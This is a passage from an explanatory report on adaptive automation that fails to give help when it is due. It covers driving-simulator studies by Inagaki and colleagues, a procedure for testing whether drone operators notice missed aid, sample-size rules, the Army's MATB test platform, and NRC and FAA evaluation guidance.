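The two-second wait made no difference to safety at 80 metres and removed most of the benefit at 50. Inagaki and colleagues conclude that a machine may need the authority to act first in an emergency, but that acting first in calm conditions risks surprising people, as it did on the Tokyo expressway. Even the emergency design notifies the driver of its actions as it takes them.

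The researchers also considered whether a backup might make drivers careless. At 50 metres, a driver with only the alert crashed 19 times, far less often than a driver who had the delayed braking and relaxed twice as fast. The researchers chose those rates rather than measuring them, so it is an open question whether a backup makes people relax that much faster.

The simulation assumes that the car always detects the emergency. If it missed one, none of the three designs would help the driver. Authority matters only after the car detects an emergency, so giving the car more of it reduces late aid but not missed aid. It may also make missed aid more dangerous, because a driver who expects the car to brake has less reason to be ready.

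### Manual spells and training with failures

Regular manual work should keep operators practised and attentive, and the 1996 experiment on engine monitoring suggests that this practice helps them catch faults in running automation. It also shows them how much they can handle alone, which might help them recognise when help is overdue. The evidence on skill is thin because, according to Johnson, only two of the 35 studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed help, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive help, because the automation had done the critical parts.

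Another experiment by Inagaki and colleagues, which comes close to deliberately withholding aid, provides some direct evidence on training with failures. Twenty students drove a simulated car with automatic cruise control through 17 trials of about three minutes each. In the first three trials, they judged for themselves when to brake. In the next seven, an alert sounded whenever the car ahead braked hard. In the eleventh, the car ahead braked hard and no alert came. Half the students also got no alert in trial 12, and everyone had correct alerts after that.

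| Students' average time to start braking | Seconds |
|---|---|
| No alert system (trial 3) | 1.62 |
| Correct alert (trial 10) | 1.29 |
| First missed alert (trial 11) | 2.63 |

Students had come to depend on the alert, and when it failed they took a second longer to brake than they had with no alert system. In the group for whom it failed a second time, students braked after 1.73 seconds, down from 3.25 at the first failure, so one failure was enough to make them watch the road again. Before the missed alert, 15 of 27 recorded comments described using the alerts to judge the situation. Afterwards only 6 of 28 did, and 20 described the alerts as a supplement to the student's own judgement.

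However, the students' ratings of the alert system recovered quickly. Inagaki and colleagues infer that the effect of a missed alert does not last and that designers should not count on it to keep drivers vigilant. If so, a single failure in training would need repeating, though the experiment does not show how often. Students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study kept checking an aid more carefully after it had failed at the start, which suggests that an early failure can have a longer effect. That aid failed by giving a diagnosis the students could see was wrong.

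The drivers could also see the failure, because the car ahead braked and the system stayed silent. Practice can teach an operator to expect failures of this kind, but a workload trigger that fails gives no such cue, so a trainee has to learn afterwards that help was due. If an instructor secretly disables the drone software for an afternoon and never mentions it, the trainee has only practiced ordinary manual work.

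## How to test whether an adaptive aid fails unnoticed

An instructor who secretly disables the drone software for an afternoon also needs to find out whether the operators noticed. The parts of a full test can be found in other experiments and in regulators' advice to evaluators.

### Deciding when help is due

Before anyone flies a mission, researchers have to write down when the aid should help. They cannot work this out from the trigger's log, because an overload that the trigger missed will not appear there.

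Suppose the drone software is meant to protect target identification and radio replies when the operator is overloaded. The researchers could have a few people fly by hand while the radio traffic rises in steps. If a third of them leave an urgent message unanswered for more than 40 seconds once traffic passes eight messages a minute, the rule might be that the software should help above that rate. The rule would apply even to an operator who copes at that level, so it does not depend on how the mission turned out.

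This rule would overlook operators who struggle for other reasons, such as tiredness. Experienced operators could find them by watching recordings with the software's status hidden and marking the moments when they would have sent a colleague to help.

### Logging each occasion

The log needs to record when help was due, the last moment when it could still affect the outcome, and when it came. The times in this invented mission are in minutes and seconds.

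| Help due | Last useful moment | Software came on | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:10 | 4:50 | 4:25 | Given |
| 11:30 | 12:10 | 12:20 | Late |
| 19:05 | 19:45 | Never | Missing |
| Not due | None | 23:40 | Unneeded |

The log should also record the trigger's reading and who did each piece of work. Misses that happen on their own go into the same log as the ones the researchers cause.

### Seeding a failure

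Researchers can make the aid fail to appear by blocking the trigger's command before it reaches the software, or make it arrive too late by holding the command until the last useful moment has passed. If operators can see the trigger's reading, blocking the command doesn't imitate a loose sensor, because the display shows a high reading with no help, whereas a loose sensor would produce a low reading. To imitate that fault, researchers have to feed the trigger false data.

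Operators need some experience with the aid before it fails, or they won't have come to expect it to work. The *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), which staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, use to evaluate control rooms, calls for training participants until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios themselves. In the drone test, the software might come on properly in three busy periods and fail in the fourth.

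Each person should meet only one seeded failure, or very few, because the first one changes how people watch. In the driving experiment by Inagaki and colleagues, students braked much sooner at the second missed alert than at the first. If an operator meets a missed aid and then a late one, only the response to the missed aid is reliable evidence, so the two failures should be tested on separate groups.

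### Asking without giving the answer away

The researchers should pause the mission soon after the failure, because operators may forget what they noticed. They could ask these questions in order:

1. How did the last five minutes go?
2. Was anything out of the ordinary?
3. What did the software do, and did you expect that?
4. Was there a time when it should have come on and didn't?

Because the third question hints at the failure and the fourth reveals it, a strict test would count operators as having noticed only if they mention the missing help in answer to the first two. The later answers are still useful because they can show, for example at question three, that an operator saw the software stay off but thought this was normal.

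Some people will report a fault when there was none, so a control group whose software worked throughout should answer the same questions at the same point. If four of 30 people in that group say that help was missing, about as many in the group whose software failed may have been guessing.

The person who asks operators whether they noticed a failure should not know which of them had one. The NRC warns that testers can steer participants with subtle cues, and that participants may give the answers they think the testers want.

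### Recording effort and neglected work

O'Hara and Higgins note that measuring whether a job got done does not show whether the operator had a high workload or poor awareness while doing it. Researchers should therefore also record unanswered messages, workload ratings and, if possible, bodily signals. They should compare these measures between a period in which they deliberately kept the aid from coming on and an equally busy period in which it came on.

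This comparison separates two kinds of operators who did not notice that the aid had failed. Some left more messages unanswered and reported a higher workload, as expected if they were compensating for the missing help without realizing it. Others worked no harder than usual, which suggests that they did not need help and that the researchers should revise the rule for when the aid turns on.

Researchers who follow the NRC's list of measures need to add their own measures of the jobs that an overloaded operator neglects, because the NRC uses "secondary task" to mean only work on the interface, such as finding the right display.

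### Trust before and after the operator knows

At the end of the mission, operators rate their trust in the software. The researchers then tell them when help was due and when it came, and ask them to rate their trust again. The drop in the rating is an estimate of false trust, because the only new information is about failures the operator had not noticed.

Part of the drop may come simply from hearing an expert criticise the system. To account for this, the researchers could tell half the operators about the misses and give the other half an equally long review of the mission that leaves out the software. If trust falls from 74 to 59 in the first group and from 74 to 71 in the second, the estimate of false trust is 12 points (15 minus 3). The researchers should tell the second group about the misses afterwards.

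Comparing trust between groups would be a weaker method. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 Army drone operators a target identification aid that was 90 percent accurate for half of them and 70 percent accurate for the rest. Neither of two trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. The researchers had planned for a large effect of one standard deviation and found less than a fifth of that. Two individual questions did show a difference, one on whether the system analysed problems consistently and one on whether operators believed it over their own judgement when unsure, but with so many questions a few may differ by chance.

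The aid's errors were false alarms, which operators could check, so ratings would probably be even less informative about times when an aid failed to come on. Asking the same person twice removes differences between people, which can hide a small effect. Operators should also estimate how many times out of ten the software came on when they needed it, so that researchers can compare their answer with the log.

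### Choosing the comparison groups

A group working entirely by hand shows how many busy periods operators can handle alone, but not what adaptation adds, because any advantage over manual work might come from having software at all. According to O'Hara and Higgins, this problem sometimes made it impossible to draw conclusions from the experiments they reviewed.

Researchers can add a comparison group with fixed automation, which is otherwise always on, and switch it off without warning during the same busy period in which the adaptive software fails to start. If 25 of 30 people with fixed automation notice the failure and only 10 of 30 with adaptive software do, the changing level of help has probably made the failure harder to see.

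Another group should have the aid switch on and off according to the schedule that someone else's trigger produced, as in the experiments that used brain recordings. Their logs will contain many moments when help was needed but did not come, without the experimenters planting them. If this group trusts the software as much as people whose own state controls it, trust ratings do not reflect the timing of help.

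Experienced operators are better participants than students because they know what a normal busy period feels like and have habits for coping with one. The NRC wants licensed operators rather than engineers or trainers. It also excludes people from the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for being good.

Operators are hard to recruit. Wilson and colleagues planned for 34 but recruited 22, partly because of the pandemic, and tested them in the evening after duty days of 12 hours or more. A sensible compromise is to use students to find faults in the procedure and save the operators for the test itself. The NRC likewise wants a pilot study whose participants do not take part in the main study.

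### How many people

If 30 operators each meet one seeded miss and all of them notice it, the true share of misses that go unnoticed could still be above zero. It is unlikely to be 10 percent or more, though, because at 10 percent the chance that all 30 would notice is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent.

In general, if none of *n* independent misses goes unnoticed, the 95 percent upper limit *p* on the unnoticed share satisfies:

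(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small *p* the limit is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug safety specialists use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) reports that regulators require it.

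The table gives the exact number of people needed, with one seeded miss each.

| Claim about unnoticed misses | Needed if everyone notices | Needed if one person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |

If 5 percent of misses go unnoticed, all 30 operators will notice in only about one test in five, so a fairly good system will usually fail. If one of the 30 does not notice, the upper limit on the share of misses that go unnoticed rises to about 15 percent. These limits use 95 percent confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99 percent confidence, showing that under 10 percent of misses go unnoticed requires 44 operators instead of 30.

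Ten operators who each face three misses by the software provide less evidence than 30 operators who each face one, because someone who habitually checks the software will probably notice all three and someone who never checks will probably notice none. A crew that works together counts as one participant. Few organisations could supply 30 crews, and in workshop papers from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), specialists discussed whether inferential statistics are meaningful in validating a control room.

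The numbers also depend on what counts as noticing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, a scorer who accepts "it felt busy" as noticing a failure could turn a poor result into a perfect one.

A test needs fewer operators to show that failures often go unnoticed than to show that they rarely do. If 18 of 30 operators miss a failure, the 95 percent interval for the share who miss it runs from about 41 to 77 percent, which is wide but enough to show a serious problem.

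### The Army's test platform

The software used for the Army aviator experiments on trust and transparency could support much of this procedure. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*. The software can automate each of its four tasks separately. Automation can take over at set times or when performance drops below a threshold, and the operator cannot switch it off until the software allows it.

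About 20 times a second, the software records the state of the tasks and whether automation is on for each. At intervals the researcher chooses, the operator hears a tone, sees a light and has ten seconds to rate their workload from 1 to 10. The software also records how long the answer takes, which might show when someone is overloaded. It can synchronise these data with bodily signals. *One size does not fit all* (2025) used the battery, with the automation switched off, and physiological measures to classify people's mental states.

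The reliability setting is of limited use for seeding misses. For the lights and radios, lower reliability makes the automation respond later, but it always responds correctly. With a ten-second limit and reliability set to 75, it responds to a light after 2.5 seconds. The setting therefore delays the responses of an aid that is already running and does not imitate a trigger that fails to start one.

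Researchers could create a trigger failure by scheduling the aid to take over in each busy period, then omitting one takeover or starting it too late. These takeovers would follow the demands of the task rather than the operator's state. To block a trigger that relies on measurements of the operator, researchers would probably have to change the program, and the Army's software is not openly available. The free OpenMATB can be modified, but its basic version has no setting for reliability.

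Non-pilots can learn the battery quickly, which makes it useful for early experiments but poor evidence about a real cockpit. NRC's *Integrated System Validation* treats how well a test represents the real system as a separate requirement from sound design and statistics, so even a large experiment on the battery would fail that requirement.

### What guidance requires of evaluators

Nuclear guidance comes closest to requiring such a test. The NRC's review model calls for scenarios that include sensor and automation failures, with the conditions that start each failure defined in advance. The scenarios should also cover high workload, sudden changes in workload and, where possible, fatigue. Evaluators should not favour scenarios they expect to end well. Testers must be independent of the design team and should allow a margin of error, because performance may vary more in real operation than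 in the test.

None of this specifically covers help that should have started but didn't. The NRC's separate guidelines on adaptive automation, which O'Hara and Higgins reproduce, require a system to announce a coming change, identify what triggers it and confirm that it has happened. A system could follow all of these and still fail to give half the aids it should, because the guidelines mostly concern changes that occur. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) is more relevant because it covers how interfaces can help operators detect faulty sensors and automation. Most of its content predates 2025, as the first draft appeared in 2010.

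There is less guidance for aviation. O'Hara and Higgins reproduce nine guidelines from the Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard. Under one, automation should help most when workload is highest, so failing to provide aid at those times would breach the guideline. Under another, automation should start when the user ignores a critical amount of information, which delays the aid. O'Hara and Higgins also describe a method by Cahill and Callari (2015) for validating adaptive cockpits, which includes checking whether pilots understand who is responsible for each task.

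O'Hara and Higgins also cite Skraaning and Strand (2015), who advise evaluators to examine the lowest scores as well as the average. For missed aids, this means looking at the operators who never noticed and those who rarely got help.

### Signs in everyday use

A company that already uses an adaptive aid cannot seed failures during real work, but its records may suggest where to look.

| Sign | How missed aids could cause it | Another possible cause |
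|---|---|---|
| Good results with rising effort or fatigue | Operators are covering for the aid | More work, or fewer staff |
| Traffic grows but the aid comes on no more often | The trigger is not detecting overload | Operators have become more skilled |
| Side jobs slip in busy periods with the aid off | Operators are protecting the main job | The side jobs matter less at those times |
| A few operators almost never get help | The trigger does not suit their signals or habits | They rarely need it |
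| The aid often starts just after the traffic peaks | Help is late | The aid protects against a second peak |
| Results do not change while the aid is out of service | Operators were already working without it | The aid is not needed for those results |

No single sign is proof, and none shows how many aids were missed. The first deserves the most attention, because managers who look only at results will see nothing wrong. The last is the easiest to check, since every system has maintenance days, but the company should compare days with similar traffic and look at the operators' fatigue as well as their results.
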